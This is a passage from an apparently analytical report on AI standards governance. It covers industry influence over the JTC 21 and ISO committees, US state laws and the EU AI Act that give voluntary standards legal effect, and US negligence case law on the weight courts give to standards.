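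She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The inquiry examined the Commission's own conduct and was not designed to measure companies' influence over JTC 21, so its outcome is not evidence that they lack undue influence there.

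### How companies can steer a text

Industry capture can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and others, who, like AI companies, may want rules that suit them.

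Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, thirteen named advocacy, ten the influence of company money on academic research, and nine the control of information. The interviews were about AI policy generally, and the experts described what they had noticed or worried about, which may differ from what matters most. The interviews are still useful because a count of seats would miss most of these channels.

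The simplest advantage an expert can have is an employer who pays for their time. Experts on JTC 21 typically cover their own travel and hotels, and an employer with offices across Europe can join several national committees by paying a fee to each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Others described similar episodes, and some suspected that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. A campaign group collected these accounts from anonymous sources, but the rules do make the practice possible and hard to detect, because members hear only a speaker's name and country.

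Companies also hold information that a committee needs. The supplier of a hospital's sepsis tool knows how often it fails after an update, while a patients' group probably does not. If the supplier's expert tells the committee that a test is impractical, the other members may have no way to check. The expert can mislead them without being dishonest, because an engineer who has only ever used one method may sincerely believe that the alternatives are too expensive.

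Writing the first draft may give the largest advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for many years, says working groups often start with a blank page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will spend on compliance. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. In six of the seven cases where the committee's progress chart named an editor for the international document, the editor was a company employee.

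The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows the strength and limits of this advantage. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard at SC 42 also edited the corresponding project at JTC 21. An expert active in both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Others objected that it did not fit the law, and JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what it could and departing from the rest. The push therefore failed in its main aim, but the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they preferred to settle matters at ISO.

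People who share a profession may also overlook the same problem. ISO's management standards treat risk as something that affects an organisation's own objectives, whether positively or negatively, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert on both committees feared that ISO's definition would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its profits, and said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law. This may not have been anyone's strategy, since the definition was familiar to people who had spent their careers writing management standards.

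Such habits of thought are hard to study from outside. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI, looking for assumptions about the technology that speakers shared and that might favour industry. Studying a standards committee in the same way would require access to its discussions, and JTC 21's minutes are closed.

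Governments can also influence the content of a standard. The White House told NIST which subjects to remove from the AI RMF, and showed a few large developers its unpublished framework on model testing. The European Commission left a third European standards body, ETSI, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI. This political pressure is different from industry capture because a government may have aims that companies dislike, but the two are hard to separate when a government wants to help its own companies sell abroad.

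### The case for company experts

Most people who can say whether a requirement for an AI system is workable are employed by companies that build or use such systems. Without them, a committee could easily specify a test that nobody can run, or one that a developer can pass without removing the danger. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. The committee still needs their knowledge to write requirements that an auditor can apply.

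Consensus rules also protect minorities, who can stop an ISO draft with a little over a quarter of the votes. Companies do not vote as a bloc either. A bank that buys an AI system wants its supplier to accept strict duties, a German manufacturer may resent rules designed around an American competitor's product, and a firm that has already paid for careful testing gains if its rivals have to do the same. What happened to ISO/IEC 42001 at JTC 21 is evidence for this view, because the committee reached a different result from the one the largest companies reportedly wanted.

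Standards also have to be workable, because a company that finds a harmonised standard impractical can try to prove by other means that it complies with the law. If most companies did that, the standard would protect nobody, even if a balanced committee wrote it. The Commission similarly says industry's role is central because companies are the standards' main users.

These arguments justify a large role for companies and show why a majority on a technical committee does not by itself prove capture. But they are stronger for technical questions than for ethical ones. Engineers are the right people to ask how to measure a sepsis tool's error rate, but they have no special authority on whether it is acceptable for the tool to miss more cases in one ethnic group than another. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy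 to interpret fundamental rights.

Blocking also helps some participants more than others. A consumer group that blocks a weak clause may get a stronger one or no clause at all. A company that would rather have no requirement gains from deadlock, at least until the law applies without a standard and the company is unsure how to comply.

### Why seats do not measure influence

Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of 55 per cent has been repeated without an explanation of how it was calculated. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts that delegating decisions to experts can be legitimate, as it is with central banks, but states as fact that over half of the whole committee's members represent corporate interests. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of who makes the committee's decisions.

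Many members do very little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If companies held half the seats on such a committee, their employees could do all of the writing or none of it. Some positions also give more influence than an ordinary seat. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they have a good opportunity to shape it beforehand.

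The same is true of groups that oppose the large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, but a count of members would include its convenor as one person among 200 or more.

Checking whether the changes each commenter asked for appeared in the next draft would give much stronger evidence of influence than a list of who commented. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did something similar for US federal regulations in *A Bias Towards Business?*, using about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. They found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

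The results of such a study would need careful interpretation. Suppose companies obtained 40 of the 100 changes they requested and civil society groups obtained 10 of 50. The companies would have succeeded twice as often, but that comparison would be misleading if most of their changes corrected terminology while the civil society groups' changes added duties to test for bias. The drafters might also have made some of the changes anyway. The method would miss decisions made in the first draft, before anyone could comment, and requests that people never made because they expected to lose.

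The AI RMF is the obvious place to try this, since the letters and both full drafts are public. For ISO/IEC 42001 and the JTC 21 standards, the comment tables would make the work easier, but outsiders cannot see them. Publishing the tables would come closer to showing who changed the text than publishing members' names, which would show only who took part. It would also expose individual experts less if each comment carried only the name of an organisation.

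### Small firms, civil society and poorer countries

Fees and travel costs are only part of what keeps smaller organisations out. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents, while some other participants had twenty years' experience of the rules. Camille Dornier, a former representative of the European consumer organisation, said multinationals had the advantage of technical knowledge and familiarity with the process.

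The EU tries to help by giving annual grants to the four organisations that have a legal right to take part without a vote. These average €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover every subject on which the EU uses standards, from toys to medical devices. Other schemes pay individual experts or help to recruit them from universities, small firms and civil society.

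The funding has increased attendance. The European Commission reports that ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and that the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, which has produced a public newsletter on AI standards. ECOS seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. Civil society groups outside the four, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, are also active. The Commission says there are more such experts than in other areas of product safety.

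It is less clear whether civil society participants have changed the standards. They told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference to the protection of fundamental rights, which is plausible but also what one would expect them to say. National bodies cast the votes, and civil society made up 4 per cent of the French committee's members and 2 per cent of the British committee's. The Commission reports that the four funded organisations believe patchy participation at national level weakens their influence. The decision in October 2025 to give six late drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work probably made it harder for people who had joined recently or could attend only some of the meetings to contribute.

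Much of the text originates at ISO. Dornier said that the funded organisations, despite their seats in Europe, have no automatic right to take part there and would have to double their resources to do so. ISO and IEC let some outside organisations join committees as liaisons, which can comment and send experts but cannot vote. Liaisons can therefore raise objections early if they can pay someone to do it.

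Poorer countries can have a full vote on SC 42 but may not have the experts to use it well. A country that joins only to vote mostly accepts or rejects what others have written. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that standards can shut out small firms and firms from the Global South if established companies capture them or if compliance costs too much. They recommend free reference software, training and public infrastructure. They base the warning on the history of other technologies and do not show that AI standards have already shut these firms out.

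Large companies sometimes pay for research on these problems too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) sets out a five-phase plan for standards bodies in which broader representation is the last phase. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and its ten advisers included two Microsoft employees, one of them the editor of ISO/IEC 42001. The authors declare no conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that Google chose the order of the phases. But under such a plan, most of the standards would be written before the underrepresented groups joined.

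## Statutes that give voluntary AI standards legal effect

The people who draft AI standards cannot enforce them, but legislatures can give them legal force. The mildest way is to make companies disclose how they use standards. Lawmakers can also require companies to consider a standard, offer a legal defence to those that follow one, presume that those companies have complied with the law, or require everyone to follow it. US states have enacted or debated all five approaches, while the EU relies mainly on the presumption of compliance.

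### Duties to disclose and to consider

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with building biological weapons. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

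The law names no particular standard and doesn't clearly require a developer to use one. The Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty as describing how a company "has incorporated" standards, which implies that it has done so. But the statute requires only a description of how the company approaches incorporating them, so a developer could probably comply by explaining why it found ISO/IEC 42001 unhelpful.

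A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, which gives the disclosure more force. If it writes that it tests every model as the AI RMF recommends and then skips the tests, it has broken the law. It doesn't have to include the AI RMF, but if it does, the state can enforce what it promised. The drawback is that developers' lawyers will prefer vague promises, which are harder to break.

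New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) requires slightly more than California's law, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle standards. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, and might use them to explain how much detail it expects.

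Both states also let developers follow federal rules on reporting safety incidents instead of the state's own. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's rules. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document meets the state's reporting requirements by doing so and violates state law if it doesn't. Voluntary federal guidance would therefore become binding on any developer that opted in. NIST's planned resources on SI incidents could qualify only if they contained reporting requirements that strict.

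Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", although some reported too little. The statutes turned this voluntary practice into law, but the practice came from the companies rather than from NIST or ISO.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators to consider standards when an AI system controls critical infrastructure, such as part of a power grid. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator must develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers guidance and standards in the latest version of" the AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. An operator could read the AI RMF, reject much of it and still comply if its policy was reasonable. It can write the policy after deploying the system, and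 a plan it prepared under federal requirements is enough.

The official text gives the ISO/IEC standard's number as "4200", evidently a misprint for 42001. The error probably has no legal consequence, since any recognised framework qualifies, but it suggests that nobody checked the reference very carefully.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original Montana bill required operators to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this stricter requirement. An operator that chooses the AI RMF must still consider the framework's advice to keep an off switch, but doesn't have to follow it.

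### Texas's defence

Texas law protects some companies that use a recognised framework. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's review for the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as an affirmative defence for companies that comply with the AI RMF, but the actual defence is narrower.

Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback from someone else, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines or through an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

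This provision does not help a company that follows NIST's advice but never notices the violation. The same defence is available to a company that uses no framework but discovers the violation through red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The defence is also less valuable because the law is hard to break by accident. Texas forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results for different groups are not enough to prove intent. A company is unlikely to discover through internal review that it intended to discriminate, unless a few employees acted without the others' knowledge. The law presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it had a framework. Individuals cannot sue under it, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

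A company that loses in court faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (IAPP, *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, 2025).

Texas and Montana both refer to the latest version of NIST's documents, so their laws can change without a vote in either legislature. The White House has already told NIST to remove subjects from the AI RMF, and a similar instruction about the Generative AI Profile could change what a company has to do to use the Texas defence. NIST's change of vocabulary is a smaller problem. The Texas statute gives the profile's full title, including the words "Artificial Intelligence", but a court would probably accept a profile with "super intelligence"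 in its title as the latest version. If it didn't, companies could still rely on another recognised framework.

### Bills that would go further

Fryc also reviewed bills pending in state legislatures in 2026, before Colorado repealed its original AI Act. Several would give standards more legal weight than California, New York, Montana or Texas does.

| Bills | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Require frontier developers to adopt a framework that incorporates or considers outside standards |
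| Illinois SB 3261, Utah HB 286, Tennessee SB 2171 and Nebraska LB 1083 | Require a public safety plan and a child protection plan that do the same, with duties for chatbot providers too |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792 | Protect companies that use outside standards from product liability suits |
| Washington HB 2157 | Presume that a company following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 complies with the law |
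| New York S 1169 | Require a risk management policy that conforms to the AI RMF or to another standard the attorney general designates |

The product liability bills could matter most to people injured by AI systems, because the bills would protect companies from victims' claims, whereas Texas's defence applies only when the attorney general sues. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices and send the attorney general a data sheet on uses, training data, risks and test results. An organisation that used the system but didn't develop it would need only a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards. A hospital might escape a claim over its sepsis tool because it had adopted the AI RMF, even if it had set its tolerance for missed cases far too high.

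New York's S 1169 would specify who decides whether a framework counts as recognised, which most of the other bills leave open. Without an official list, a company can't be sure that its chosen framework qualifies until it needs the protection.

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. They should increase demand for standards, because an auditor needs criteria to judge a company against.

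Those criteria could also come from a state body instead of NIST or ISO. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, SB 813 would create a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. The minimum standards would be for checking whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards for identifying systems that went well beyond them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues for something similar at national level. The advocacy group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from industry's own commitments. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Under such a law, the official standard might take much of its content from the AI RMF, but would probably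 replace it as the benchmark for judging developers.

### Colorado's mandate and its repeal

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further than any other state's law. It covered high-risk AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, medical care and similar matters. Organisations using these systems had to run a risk management programme in line with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Fryc notes that the law also gave developers, deployers and "other persons" an affirmative defence against the attorney general if they complied with one of these frameworks.

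When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A working group began revising the act, and its start date moved from February to June 2026. Businesses objected strongly. The AI company x.AI then asked a federal court to block the law. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it, and the court made that agreement an order.

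On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, which both houses had passed by overwhelming majorities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless x.AI's challenge delays it. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Organisations must tell people when they use such a tool. If an organisation turns someone down, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The person can have factual errors corrected and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give their customers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations.

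Colorado's legislators dropped the duty to run a risk management programme, along with the references to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. They also dropped the affirmative defence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies instead usually get 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. They can lose that opportunity if they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The right to cure expires at the start of 2030.

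Colorado had the AI RMF in statute for two years, but during that time no company had to comply with the provision or could use the defence. No court ever decided how closely a programme had to match the framework. A statutory reference is therefore stronger evidence that the AI RMF is a benchmark if the statute has taken effect and been enforced.

The repeal is weaker evidence against the AI RMF itself. The criticism Davis Wright Tremaine describes was about complexity and burden. Lawmakers removed the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care together, and without a duty of care, companies had much less need for a defence based on showing they had been careful.

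Goodwin still expects the frameworks to have some influence in Colorado. Under the new law, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to their relative fault, and a contract can't shift one party's share to the other. Each therefore has a reason to document its testing, and a well-known framework is a convenient way to do so. This is plausible, although Goodwin sells compliance advice and so has an interest in predicting demand for it. A Colorado judge would also be free to give the AI RMF no weight.

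The weaker references in other states have lasted longer, but the oldest dates only from 2025. They may also be safer from legal challenge, since a developer has little reason to sue over a duty to describe its use of standards. It has more reason to challenge a mandate, which can require it to change what it does.

Before the repeal, Fryc concluded that the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 were becoming de facto legal requirements. The state laws now in force do not by themselves support that conclusion, because none requires companies to follow either document. Fryc's argument also rests on how courts treat industry standards in negligence cases, where a standard can be considered even if no statute mentions it.

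### The EU's presumption of conformity

Under the "New Approach", a policy the EU adopted in 1985, a law contains only essential requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical detail, as the European Ombudsman explains. The AI Act follows this model for high-risk systems. For example, it requires a provider to have a risk management system but leaves much of the method to JTC 21's standard on the subject.

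Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, systems that conform to a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity with the requirements" of the act once the European Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a provider that follows the risk management standard is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements, which need a separate standard. The Commission says an annex to each cited standard will show which clause covers which legal requirement.

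Providers can still prove compliance in some other way, but for some products this means using an outside assessor as well as doing extra paperwork. EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. A toy maker that puts a high-risk AI system in its product can keep that option only if it also applies standards, or an official substitute, covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

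The official substitute is a set of common specifications written by the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 41* page gives two conditions for adopting them. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request for standards, missed the deadline, departed from the request or done too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, there must be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal or likely to be cited there within a reasonable period.

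JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline, which satisfied the first condition. The second is harder to satisfy while the committee keeps promising to finish soon, so the Commission cannot easily step in during an ordinary delay. Before adopting specifications, the Commission must also consult an advisory forum and put the text through a procedure that involves the member states.

Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they put more pressure on companies that depart from them, because a provider that does not comply must justify its own solution and show that it is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications when it later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. Committee members who do not want officials to write the rules therefore have a reason to finish their own standard.

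### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models means a company doesn't have to devise and defend its own method of compliance, though it does not create a presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign and has no harmonised standard to follow must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

In July 2026, EU lawmakers confirmed the code's weaker status in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Its preamble describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and companies can rely on the code only if it passes. The code could lose much of its importance if the Commission cites a harmonised standard for general-purpose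 models, since companies that followed the standard would get the stronger protection under Article 40.

### Two rulings on the status of standards

Private organisations hold the copyright in harmonised standards, yet the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised its preparation and given it legal effect by publishing its reference. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, and pyrite, a mineral in the rock, swelled and damaged the building. The contract called for rock that met the Irish version of the standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court had asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

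They also held that the presumption that a product was fit for use under EU product law did not settle whether the seller had met its duties under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, a company that has followed every harmonised standard under the AI Act might still lose a contract claim. National courts would have to decide how much its compliance counted.

In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission had refused mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of the law.

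Once the Commission has cited a standard under the AI Act, anyone should therefore be able to request a copy from the Commission. The ruling does not require the standards bodies to publish their catalogue online for free. It also does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, which must be paid for and which the Commission has not cited under the AI Act. Montana's legislators have named, or tried to name, that standard in a statute.

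### The 2026 postponement

Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027. AI systems in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one reason for the extension. The regulation's preamble cites "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance", as well as member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had warned in 2024 that committees were struggling to agree on what to write. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that problems with technical standards contributed to the extension.

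The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start date more closely to the standards. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with final dates in case it never did. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Under the proposal, a disagreement in JTC 21 could have changed when a public law took effect. With fixed dates, companies know when they have to comply, but they may again have to do so without standards.

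The delay is good evidence that harmonised standards matter in practice, even though the AI Act does not require providers to use them. In principle, the duties could have applied on time without the standards, but EU lawmakers decided that starting without standards and other guidance would raise costs too much. The authorities were also late, and politicians wanted to simplify EU rules generally, so the lack of standards alone may not have been enough to cause the delay.

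The regulation also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, so that the maker of a medical device with AI in it could follow one set of documents for both. The bodies will have to build these on the standards that JTC 21 has been struggling to finish.

### One hiring tool in Texas, Colorado and the EU

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering how it develops the software. In 2028, with the laws as they now stand, a customer complains that the software ranks women below equally qualified men.

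In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that the company intended to discriminate, and the unequal rankings would not be enough. If there was evidence of intent, the company could use its certificate to argue that it substantially complied with a recognised framework. It would have to persuade the court that a management system standard counts as a risk management framework, which seems likely, and it would need to have found the violation through its own internal review. It might not need the certificate here, because the same defence also covers violations found through customer feedback.

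Colorado's new law gives the certificate no formal role. Whether or not the developer is certified, the employer must notify applicants, explain rejections and offer a human review where reasonable, and the developer must document its tool. The certificate could help the developer in a discrimination case, where the court divides liability by fault, but it would show only that the company had procedures for managing risk. Test results for this particular tool would be more persuasive. Under the repealed act, the developer could have cited its compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as a defence against the attorney general. The employer would still have needed its own risk programme, since the certificate covers only the developer.

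In the EU, hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act, and the provider assesses its own compliance. The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The company could reuse some of the records it prepared for the certificate, but it would have to check them against the act's requirements or whatever standards the Commission had cited by then.

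However, if the company first sold the same version of its tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties would not apply until it significantly changed the design. Providers of tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

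## Court rulings on whether a standard defines reasonable care

Individuals cannot sue under Texas's AI law, and state officials enforce the frontier AI statutes in California and New York. An American harmed by an AI system will therefore usually rely on older law, mainly negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. A judge or jury decides whether the defendant fell short by asking what a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position, and may consider published standards as evidence.

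### Custom as evidence

Courts were comparing defendants' conduct with other people's long before anyone published technical standards. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire damaged nearby buildings. He had sincerely believed the hay was safe, but the court judged him by what a prudent person would have done.

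A defendant who did what everyone else was doing is harder to judge. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) as the usual starting point. Tugboats towing coal barges had no working radio receivers, missed a storm forecast and lost the barges. The owners argued that radios were not yet customary on tugs. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

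Hand's sentence went further than the case required, since some tugs did carry radios. But later courts accepted the principle that custom is evidence of reasonable care and does not define it. Custom can also count against a defendant. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was hurt when a shower door made of ordinary glass broke. The landlord had kept the door even though shatterproof glass had become usual. New York's highest court considered the custom powerful evidence against the landlord, but the jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable.

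The main exception is medical malpractice, where the profession's own practice largely defines the standard of care. If courts treated AI developers the same way, following a recognised framework might come close to deciding a case. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will, partly because AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its members.

A statute can also set the standard of care. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Driving at night without lights is a classic example. The AI RMF is not a law, so ignoring it is not negligence per se.

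### A company that follows the standard and is still negligent

Hand later expressed his approach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, a court should compare B with the reduction in expected loss.

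Suppose a company that follows the AI RMF sells its sepsis tool to hospitals that treat 1,000 sepsis patients a year. Its managers decide to tolerate 20 missed cases a year and record that decision. They test the tool, find that it misses 15, and release it. Their engineers had proposed a second check on blood results, which would have cut the misses to 5 at a cost of $300,000 a year. Assume that one missed case in ten leads to a serious injury that an alert would have prevented, and that each injury causes a $2 million loss.

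- Injuries the check would prevent each year: (15 − 5) × 1/10 = 1
- Expected loss it would prevent: 1 × $2 million = $2 million
- Burden of the check: $300,000

The check costs far less than the harm it would prevent, so under the formula the company was negligent to leave it out. The company had stayed within its own tolerance, but that tolerance was too generous. If the check had cost $3 million a year, leaving it out would not have been negligent, even if a published standard had recommended it.

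Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and the two sides would dispute every number, but the AI RMF might make some of the numbers easier to find. A company that tests its tool and records the error rate creates evidence of P. The engineers' rejected proposal would show that the managers knew about the check and its cost. Such records help a careful company but can damage one whose managers read them and did nothing.

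### The survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu studied how US courts use standards in practice. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", combined with terms for negligence or defective design. They also searched for standards from particular engineering bodies and for disputes over safer alternative designs. They reviewed the results by hand and kept the 107 cases that discussed in substance how a standard bore on the court's decision.

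The main finding is that "compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself." In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), for example, a federal court treated an electrical safety code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of whether the company had taken due care. The company's breach of a government permit had a stronger effect. It supported a finding of negligence per se because the permit was legally binding.

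The survey yields seven questions that courts tend to ask about a standard.

| Question | Example from the survey |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | *Church Insurance v. Trippe* (2005): standards were largely irrelevant to a manufacturing fault but could help in judging a design |
| What is the standard supposed to prove? | *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008): the plaintiff could use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible |
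| Who wrote it, and how? | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022): ISO's drafting process made its standards more trustworthy |
| Does it apply to this defendant and this risk? | *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005): workplace safety rules written for employers were irrelevant to a manufacturer |
| Does it date from the right time? | *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002): a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974 |
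| Did the expert use it properly? | *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001): the court excluded an expert who listed standards but never applied them |
| Does a law make it more than evidence? | *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021): following federal standards created a presumption in Toyota's favour, which the plaintiff could rebut |

The counts of committee members can be useful in court when a party questions who wrote a standard. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted evidence that the committee behind a supposed consensus standard might not represent a broad range of interests. A plaintiff could try the same argument against ISO/IEC 42001, but would have trouble finding out who wrote it. NIST's public comment process is easier to defend, at least for version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

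Applicability could be a bigger problem for the AI RMF, which NIST wrote for almost any organisation and any use of AI, so an expert would have to explain which part a particular developer neglected and how that led to the injury. Timing will also be difficult, since a company may update a model many times between release and an accident. A plaintiff may have more success using NIST's guidance to show that a precaution was feasible. The Generative AI Profile, for example, could support an argument that developers knew of a type of test and could have run it.

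Compliance can help a company most when the plaintiff asks for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal court rejected punitive damages partly because the forklift met the relevant safety standards. Even then, compliance does not always protect a company. Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers followed industry standards but resisted a safer design to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

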